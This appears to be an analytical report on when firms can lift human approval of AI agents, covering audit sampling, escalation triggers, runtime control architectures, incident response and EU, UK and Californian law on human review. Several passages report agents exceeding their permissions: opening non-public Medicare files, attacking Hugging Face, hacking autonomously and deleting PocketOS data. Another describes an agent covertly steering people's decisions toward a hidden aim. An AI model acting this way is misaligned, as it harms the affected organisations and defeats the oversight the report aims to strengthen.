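On more than a third of such days, the audit would find no serious errors, even though they cost the retailer $3,000, at $150 each. Checking a bigger sample would reveal the problem sooner but cost more.

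| Refunds audited each day | Chance of seeing a serious error that day | Average days until staff see one | Average harm by then | Daily cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 3.0 | $9,000 | $22 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 | $4,700 | $56 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.2 | $3,500 | $111 |
| 200 | 98% | 1.0 | $3,100 | $222 |

The last row is the 20% sample in the agent's original mandate. The costs assume that an audit takes two minutes and that staff finish it the same day.

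Auditing 50 refunds instead of 20 costs $33 more a day and saves about $4,300 each time a problem like the faulty update occurs, so it pays for itself if such problems occur at least once every 130 working days. Going from 50 to 200 costs $167 more a day and saves only about $1,700 per problem, so it pays for itself only if they occur at least once every ten working days. The retailer might still want the larger sample for the agent's first few weeks, when problems are more likely.

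Delay can matter more than sample size. If staff audited 250 refunds every Friday instead of 50 a day, they would do the same amount of work and almost certainly find the problem. But by Friday evening the agent would have made about 100 serious errors, costing $15,000.

Rarer errors take longer to find, though about as many occur first. By the rule of three, staff must audit about 150 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 2% of them, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. At 50 audits a day, that takes three days or 60 days, and in both cases the agent makes about 60 such errors in the meantime. The figure depends on the share of refunds that staff audit:

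3 ÷ 5% = 60

If 60 errors of a particular kind would be intolerable, a 5% random audit can't be the main protection against them. Complaints may reveal some errors. A customer whose refund went to an old account will probably call within a week, but one who received money she wasn't owed probably won't.

#### When should an audit raise an alarm?

The mandate restores approval as soon as the agent pays the wrong person, even though the retailer has decided that it can tolerate serious errors in up to 0.5% of cases. The table shows how often a day's sample of 50 would contain at least one serious error at different true error rates.

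| Serious errors in the sample | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| At least two | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

Under the mandate's rule, the audit would bring back human approval about once every 20 working days for an agent that is five times better than it needs to be. Requiring two errors in a day before suspension would cause few false alarms, but the audit would then miss the faulty update on about three days in four.

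The retailer can use both lines. After one wrong payment, the duty manager gets a call and looks for the cause. Two in a day suspend the agent automatically. On Monday, the old bank details in a single wrong payment might be enough to point her to the update, and she could then suspend the agent without waiting for another error.

### Which cases should the agent pass to a person?

The audit covers completed refunds, but escalation can also stop a doubtful refund before the agent pays it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public-sector organisation that replaced routine approval with this kind of escalation. Its agent receives documents and emails, works out which department should handle each one, writes a summary and forwards the item by email.

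In one version of the system, an expert reviewed each classification, its summary and a written justification before the agent sent anything. As the classifier improved, the expected number of misdirected items fell low enough that the organisation no longer thought every item needed review, so it dropped the approval step. An expert now reviews only the items for which the classifier's confidence is below a cut-off, and the agent sends the rest by itself. The agent still writes a justification for every item, so the organisation has a record of the ones nobody reviewed.

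The organisation lifted approval because of a result and put something specific in its place, which is close to what Baumann asks for. But Safin and Balta don't give the cut-off, the error rate that justified the change or the error rate since. The cut-off also works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, because an item it misclassifies with high confidence goes out without review.

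The organisation relies on the recipients to notice such mistakes, so Safin and Balta treat sending the email as reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), however, gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both descriptions can be right, because a colleague can forward a misdirected invoice to the right person, but the organisation can't undo revealing its contents to a stranger.

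Confidence is only one possible trigger, and the retailer would probably want four.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The claim is for more than $100 | A large claim split into small ones |
| Uncertainty | The agent's confidence is below a tested cut-off | Confident mistakes |
| Novelty | The claim involves a carrier that wasn't in the trial | Fraud that looks like an ordinary claim |
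| Cumulative exposure | It is the customer's third refund in 30 days | One-off errors, and fraudsters with several accounts |

Every trigger adds to reviewers' workload. If each of the four applies to 10% of claims, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of claims go to a person. These are the difficult claims, so each might take five minutes to decide carefully. The retailer would then need 4.8 reviewers, compared with 5.6 to approve all 1,000 claims at two minutes each. That would bring back most of the approval queue and the approval fatigue that goes with it. Safin and Balta also warn that escalating too often, or without explaining the problem clearly, erodes people's trust in the system.

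The retailer could instead start from how much time its staff have. One reviewer with six hours a day can decide 72 difficult claims. To leave room for busy periods, the triggers should send her about 58, or 6% of the total. If far more claims than that deserve a person's attention, the retailer should hire another reviewer or let the agent decide fewer kinds of claim, rather than loosen the triggers to fit the staffing.

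### What happens while a case waits?

An escalated refund needs a default until someone answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design that makes this need unusually clear. Its reasoning plane decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The other four planes enforce the decision through the network, the agent's identity and credentials, the machine it runs on and the data it can reach.

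Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. "Escalate" works as follows:

1. The system suspends the agent and saves its current state.
2. It sends the case and its context to a higher authority.
3. The agent stays suspended until that authority responds.
4. The response can be any of the six operations, so a manager could let a refund go ahead but lower the amount.

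Tallam's definition of "escalate" includes no time limit, so a customer could wait indefinitely if the duty manager is ill. "Pause" can have a time limit, but the agent resumes when the limit expires. A retailer that used "pause" for doubtful refunds would therefore pay them whenever its staff were too busy to review them in time. The retailer needs to use "escalate" and add a deadline, after which the case goes to a deputy and the refund remains unpaid. Tallam also allows the higher authority to be another agent or an automated workflow, so a firm that wants a person to decide has to specify one.

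The architecture is mostly a proposal. Tallam tested the decision-making software, which took microseconds per decision, but hasn't yet evaluated the full system with a live agent.

Waiting can also cause harm, and how much depends on the case. A customer may not mind a day's delay to an $80 refund, though she should get a message saying that a person is looking at it. If the agent pauses halfway through moving a database, the delay may do damage. For each class of decision, the firm should choose the state in which the agent waits and test that this state is safe.

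An alarm about the agent differs from an escalated claim because the agent can keep deciding other claims until someone responds. If refund claims arrive evenly around the clock, the agent decides about 21 in the 30 minutes the duty manager has to respond, so it can pay out at most about $2,100. If the alarm sounds at 8 p.m. and nobody sees it until 8 a.m., the agent can pay out up to $50,000. The retailer should therefore have the software suspend the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and let the manager decide whether to restart it.

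The manager also has a better chance of undoing mistakes if the money hasn't left. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent creates a provisional record that takes effect only after a separate step. The retailer could hold the day's refunds as pending and release them at 6 p.m., after the audit. The manager could then cancel Monday's wrong payments instead of trying to recover them. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but no one would have to approve each refund.

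### How does people's work change?

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best available evidence on how people supervise an agent as they gain experience. It found that newer users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

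Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that the aim should be to make sure people can monitor agents and intervene.

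The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. The default settings at the time required approval, so some users may have taken a while to change them. Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder is more sceptical of the results, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Not every interruption is an act of oversight, either. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, and it has a commercial interest in lighter approval rules.

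Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. This resembles escalation triggered by uncertainty, although Anthropic accepts that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

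Software is also an unusually easy case, because developers can test code before they release it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Supervising agents still takes a lot of time. Anthropic studied its own workforce in October 2026 and found that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* dates the rise to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 and says that managing agents includes setting up, directing and supervising them. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

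The study also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, and it called human attention the bottleneck. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, but an employee who hurries through its questions may miss an important one, so the finding doesn't mean that people should answer faster.

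Firms that lift approval should therefore plan for their approvers' work to change as well as shrink. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The retailer's former approvers would audit samples, decide difficult claims and investigate alarms. These tasks take more skill than clicking through 1,000 requests, so the retailer may need fewer people but will probably have to train them better.

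### How quickly do firms notice and respond?

A firm can be slow to detect an agent's action or slow to escalate it. Detection time runs from the action until the firm learns of it, and escalation time runs from then until the person or body that needs to act has been told.

An incident in Australia shows why a firm should measure detection and escalation separately. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Detection therefore took about one to three months, and escalation to the government took another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

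The two delays need different remedies. Better monitoring might have revealed the access in June, while a rule requiring the company to notify an affected organisation within, say, 72 hours would have shortened the time between learning of the access and telling the government. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had read, but it could have sent a short warning first so that the government could start its own investigation. Speed was especially important because nobody could reverse the access.

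The victim of an agent's actions sometimes notices them before the firm running the agent does. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A firm that measures detection time only from its own first alarm would miss most of that delay.

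#### Taking authority back

Firms have also withdrawn autonomy after incidents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Gizmodo reports that Anthropic paused AI testing after autonomous hacks. In another case, OpenAI paused its internal use of a model designed for long-horizon tasks, which take many steps over a long period. It later restored limited access and monitored sequences of actions.

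Monitoring an agent's sequence of actions can catch it breaking a limit through individually permitted steps. Tallam's design tracks what the agent has already done, so reading a confidential file can rule out sending an external message later in the session.

OpenAI restored access in a narrower form and with an added control, which is also a better model than ending a pause after a fixed number of days. But adding a control doesn't show that it works. Before restoring full access, a firm should replay the sequence that caused the pause and confirm that the new monitor stops it, then try variations that its developers haven't seen. If the agent has been changed, the firm needs to meet the evidence threshold again from the start.

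The retailer would find it harder to restore approval than its mandate suggests. Approving 1,000 claims a day takes 5.6 reviewers. If the retailer has kept only one, she can clear 180 a day, leaving 820 customers waiting after the first day. The retailer could train other staff to help at short notice, or have the payment system temporarily limit the agent to refunds under $20, so that people need to approve only those of $20 or more. It should also rehearse the return to approval, and have staff decide the audited claims from scratch so that they stay in practice.

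### Can monitoring be as nominal as approval?

Auditors can become as inattentive as approvers if they rarely find errors. If 0.1% of refunds contain a serious error, someone who audits 50 a day will find one about once a month. Inc. Russia reports a similar warning from a Drexel University professor, who says employees get used to checks that rarely change the result.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that control weakens when oversight is slower than the system it oversees, and that an executive has authority in name only if software carries out her strategy through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. Rules and investigations then detect a gradual decline only after it has done damage. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements from actual firms, but the Medicare incident fits it quite well.

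Monitoring has some advantages over approval. The retailer's auditor reviews 50 cases a day instead of 1,000, can spend several minutes on each and can make her own decision before she sees the agent's. Reviewers tend to do better under these conditions. Automated limits also aren't affected by fatigue, and a suspended agent stays suspended while people decide what to do. For the refund agent, these advantages probably outweigh the disadvantage of finding some errors after the money has gone, because each loss is small.

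Whether they exist in practice is something the retailer can test:

- Plant known errors in the audit sample. If the auditor catches only half of them, the chance that she notices Monday's problem on the first day falls from 64% to about 40%.
- Send people a random sample of the cases that the software didn't flag. At Anthropic, for example, this would give some idea of what the automated ranking misses before the 50 transcripts a week reach a person.
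- Trigger a test alarm at an inconvenient hour, without warning the duty manager. Record when she answers, when she suspends the agent and when the last payment leaves.
- Look up what happened after past alarms. If the manager restarted the agent every time without finding a cause, either the triggers are too sensitive or she has stopped investigating.

The test alarm probably reveals the most, because it covers every step from the signal to the stopped payment. It could show that alarms go to a former employee's phone, a fault that would not be visible in the mandate.

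## Which decisions must stay with a person whatever the record shows?

The retailer could let its refund agent pay simple claims alone because the agent had a good record and staff could step in when something went wrong. (All figures about the retailer are illustrative.) For some other decisions, a firm might have both and still keep a person in charge permanently, on one of three grounds:

- Law: a statute requires a person to make the decision or take part in it.
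- Irreversible harm: a mistake would do severe damage that nobody could undo.
- Entitlement: the person affected has a claim to another person's decision, however accurate the software is.

A firm needs to know why it is keeping a decision with a person, because each reason can stop applying in a different way. Legislators can change a statute, and engineers can sometimes make an action reversible. An entitlement to a human decision, if it exists, doesn't depend on the agent's error rate.

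### Does the EU AI Act require approval of every action?

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in those areas counts. Annex I includes AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

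The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
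- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

Someone on the loop can do all of this without approving anything in advance. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider may still conclude that a particular system needs prior approval.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

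High-risk systems don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework does not mandate human oversight, though people sometimes cite it alongside the Act as if it did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in 2023 for voluntary use. It recommends that organisations define and document how people oversee their AI systems, but a company has to follow it only if something else, such as a contract, requires it.

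### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

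Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve". The human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

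Under draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (the Information Commission since September 2026), the reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer must do this for every decision, before it takes effect. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

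Spot checks don't count as human involvement, because they miss some decisions. If the refund agent's decisions were significant enough for these rules to apply, all 1,000 of its daily refunds would be solely automated. The retailer's staff audit only 50 of them, and only after the agent has decided.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (DUAA) loosened the UK's rules on solely automated decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

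The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The retailer's employee could refuse any request but had little time to read it. That would be enough human involvement under this test, but probably not under the one for ordinary organisations.

The regulator expects approval thresholds for agents to be proportionate to the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It also suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner and set its purpose and permissions, which covers part of a mandate.

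### What does California's ban on AI-only firing require?

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output.

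National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute never defines "primarily relies". Employers can't easily exploit this gap by staying silent, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. The law doesn't cover hiring or promotion. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that did.

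A weakness of the corroboration rule is that it lets the reviewer rely only on the data behind the system's output, without consulting other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that assesses staff, and it recommends dismissing the refund employee because she stopped only half of the planted errors. A manager who checks the same test results will find that the figure is correct. He would have to look elsewhere or ask the employee to learn that she had 29 seconds per case and couldn't see customers' earlier claims.

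### Can a legally required reviewer be useless?

The laws differ in what they require of the reviewer.

| Rule | Competence | Time | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | No minimum | Power to override the output and stop the system |
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Competence to change the decision | No minimum | Authority to change the decision |
| UK rules, under the draft guidance | Training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | No minimum, but review must come before the decision takes effect | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
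| California's SB 947 | No requirement | No minimum | The employer can't use output that the reviewer rejects |

None of them sets a minimum time per case or requires the organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An employer could therefore appoint a trained manager with full authority to refuse, give him 60 dismissal files to review in one afternoon, and plausibly claim to have complied. SB 947 protects employees who assert their own rights under it, but it doesn't clearly protect a manager who displeases his superiors by refusing to corroborate.

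Some expert reviewers do catch errors, so a forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far in objecting that the Act relies on human oversight with no evidence that it works. But the Act's answer to automation bias is that overseers should be able to remain aware of it, which may not be enough. In the hiring and lending experiment in Italy and Germany, a biased system shifted professionals' choices even though the researchers had warned them about it.

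Regulators could act against nominal review. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and UK law requires "meaningful" involvement. A regulator could reasonably decide that a 29-second review meets neither requirement. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) already cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Until regulators or courts set a clearer standard, a firm that wants its legally required reviewer to be useful has to do more than these laws spell out.

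### Which harms are too serious to delegate?

An agent's record can't rule out very rare disasters, and monitoring is little help if the first error leaves no chance to correct it. The strongest candidates for permanent human approval on this ground are therefore decisions where an error would cause harm that is both severe and irreversible. An $80 refund to the wrong person doesn't meet that test because the loss is minor, even if it is hard to recover. Neither does taking a website offline, which may be expensive but which staff can reverse.

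In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to companies that use AI agents to develop more advanced AI. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and worry that a company could unknowingly hand control of its research to an agent with harmful goals. That agent could then influence how its successors are trained and tested. People at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, but it is unclear which of these the companies have committed to leaving with people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which.

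Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to develop a standard under which AI companies would disclose three things:

- a list of go/no-go decisions that they will not delegate, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or shutting down agents;
- the share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people override when deciding these matters;
- every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

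A list of decisions reserved for people would not by itself show that people really make them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. They don't report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent influenced their choices. But it does show that a person can approve a decision that matches someone else's hidden aim.

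Planting flawed proposals is a good way to test this. The US Transportation Security Administration does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. But screeners see many bags a day, while a company may approve only a few large training runs a year. If it planted five flawed proposals and people overrode all five, the true override rate could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate people would override all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). As on the refund desk, the company would also have to count wrong refusals and allow for reviewers being more alert because they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues also recommend independent examination of companies' practices, which Apollo might do itself.

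A harder objection is that people make irreversible mistakes too. If an agent wrongly approved a database deletion once in 10,000 cases and an engineer did so once in 1,000, irreversibility would be no reason to prefer the engineer. It would still justify a second check that fails for different reasons than the agent does. A person can provide that check if she has her own source of information, but she adds very little by reading the agent's summary and agreeing with it.

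Firms should also try to remove the harm before they make approval permanent. If PocketOS's provider had kept deleted volumes for 30 days, the agent's deletion would have been a nuisance that staff could reverse. Nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published, so the case for keeping the decision to publish with people is much stronger.

### Do people owe each other some decisions?

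Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced SB 947, said that no worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a "robo boss", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). He also said that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgments, a separate objection that better software could resolve. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that the unions behind the 2025 bill used the slogan "bosses should have souls", an objection that would remain however good the software became.

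Some people might object to letting an AI agent dismiss employees even if it never made a mistake about who met the company's criteria for dismissal. They must think that an employee is owed something besides accuracy. She might be owed a hearing from someone who can decide that the criteria shouldn't apply, perhaps because she was late while her child was in hospital. She might also be owed a justification from whoever takes away her livelihood, and that person should have to live with having done it. Software can process an explanation about the hospital, but it can't bear that kind of responsibility for the dismissal.

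An employee with a prejudiced manager may prefer that software make the decision. In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that such a right is justified and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. The argument for a human decision also doesn't support nominal approval, because a manager who signs without reading has given the employee neither a hearing nor a justification.

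Lawmakers seem to treat human involvement as something the affected person can give up. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions with explicit consent, and California lets a collective bargaining agreement waive SB 947 if it meets certain conditions. Lawmakers differ on when a person must be involved. California requires one before a dismissal, while the UK often allows a machine to decide first and a person to hear the objection later. Which is better probably depends on what happens to the affected person between the decision and the review. A customer can wait a day for someone to reconsider an $80 refund, but an employee may miss her rent while she contests a dismissal.

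### How do the three grounds apply to a refund and a dismissal?

| Ground | Simple refund of up to $100 | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Probably no duty to have a person approve it | California requires a person's corroboration if the employer relies primarily on a system; the GDPR restricts solely automated dismissal |
| Irreversible harm | Small, and the retailer can cap it | Reinstatement restores the job but not always the lost income or reputation |
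| Entitlement | Weak, and a hearing afterwards would satisfy it | Strong, and the hearing should come first |

None of the grounds requires permanent human approval of simple refunds, so the retailer can use the agent's record to decide whether to lift it. The legal answer is the least certain, because the ICO's test of a significant decision includes its effect on someone's financial circumstances, and $100 may matter a great deal to a customer who can't otherwise buy food this week. The agent won't know which customers those are, and the ICO advises organisations that can't identify such people to apply the safeguards to everyone. For the retailer, that could mean telling all customers that software decided their claim and letting anyone refused ask for a person to review the decision, which is far cheaper than having staff approve 1,000 claims a day.

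Suppose the agent instead concludes from the same claim that the customer is a fraudster, closes her account and shares her name with other shops. This could damage her reputation in ways the retailer can't repair, and she should be able to answer the accusation before the retailer acts on it. The retailer should reserve that decision for a person even if the agent is right about fraud 99.9% of the time.

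All three grounds apply to dismissals, so a person has to make the decision, after hearing from the employee. None of them prevents an agent from collecting attendance records or drafting a summary.

### When is permanent approval governance?

Permanent human approval can be governance if the firm states its reason and measures whether the approval serves it. In the dismissal agent's mandate, the row for the evidence threshold could read: "None. The law requires a person's involvement, and we think employees are owed a hearing before they lose their jobs." Others can check the reason only if the firm states it. If the retailer wrote that the EU AI Act requires it to approve every refund, a lawyer could correct the mistake.

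The right measure of quality depends on the ground:

- For law, the firm keeps a record of what the reviewer saw, when she saw it and what she could change, and checks the record against the rule.
- For irreversible harm, it measures her catch rate, since she is there to stop errors.
- For entitlement, it checks whether the employee was able to speak to the person deciding before the decision, and how often what she said changed the result.

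A reviewer can do well on one of these and badly on another. A manager might listen carefully to every employee and still miss a fault in the attendance software.

Careful review is practical here because the decisions are rare. If the retailer considers 12 dismissals a year, four hours on each would total 48 hours, less than two days' work for the team that would carefully review every refund. But with so few cases, the catch rate is harder to measure, and putting a fake dismissal among the real ones could frighten a real employee. The retailer could instead give each of its ten managers ten old files with the names changed, half of them containing a serious error. That would provide 50 flawed files and 50 sound ones, enough to show whether the managers as a group are judging the cases or approving them without real scrutiny.

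Even if no error rate would end human approval, the firm should still review its reason for requiring it on a fixed date. A British employer that wrote its policy on dismissals in 2025 would have based it on an article of law that Parliament has since replaced. The employer might well keep a person in charge of dismissals, but it could no longer give the old rule as the reason.
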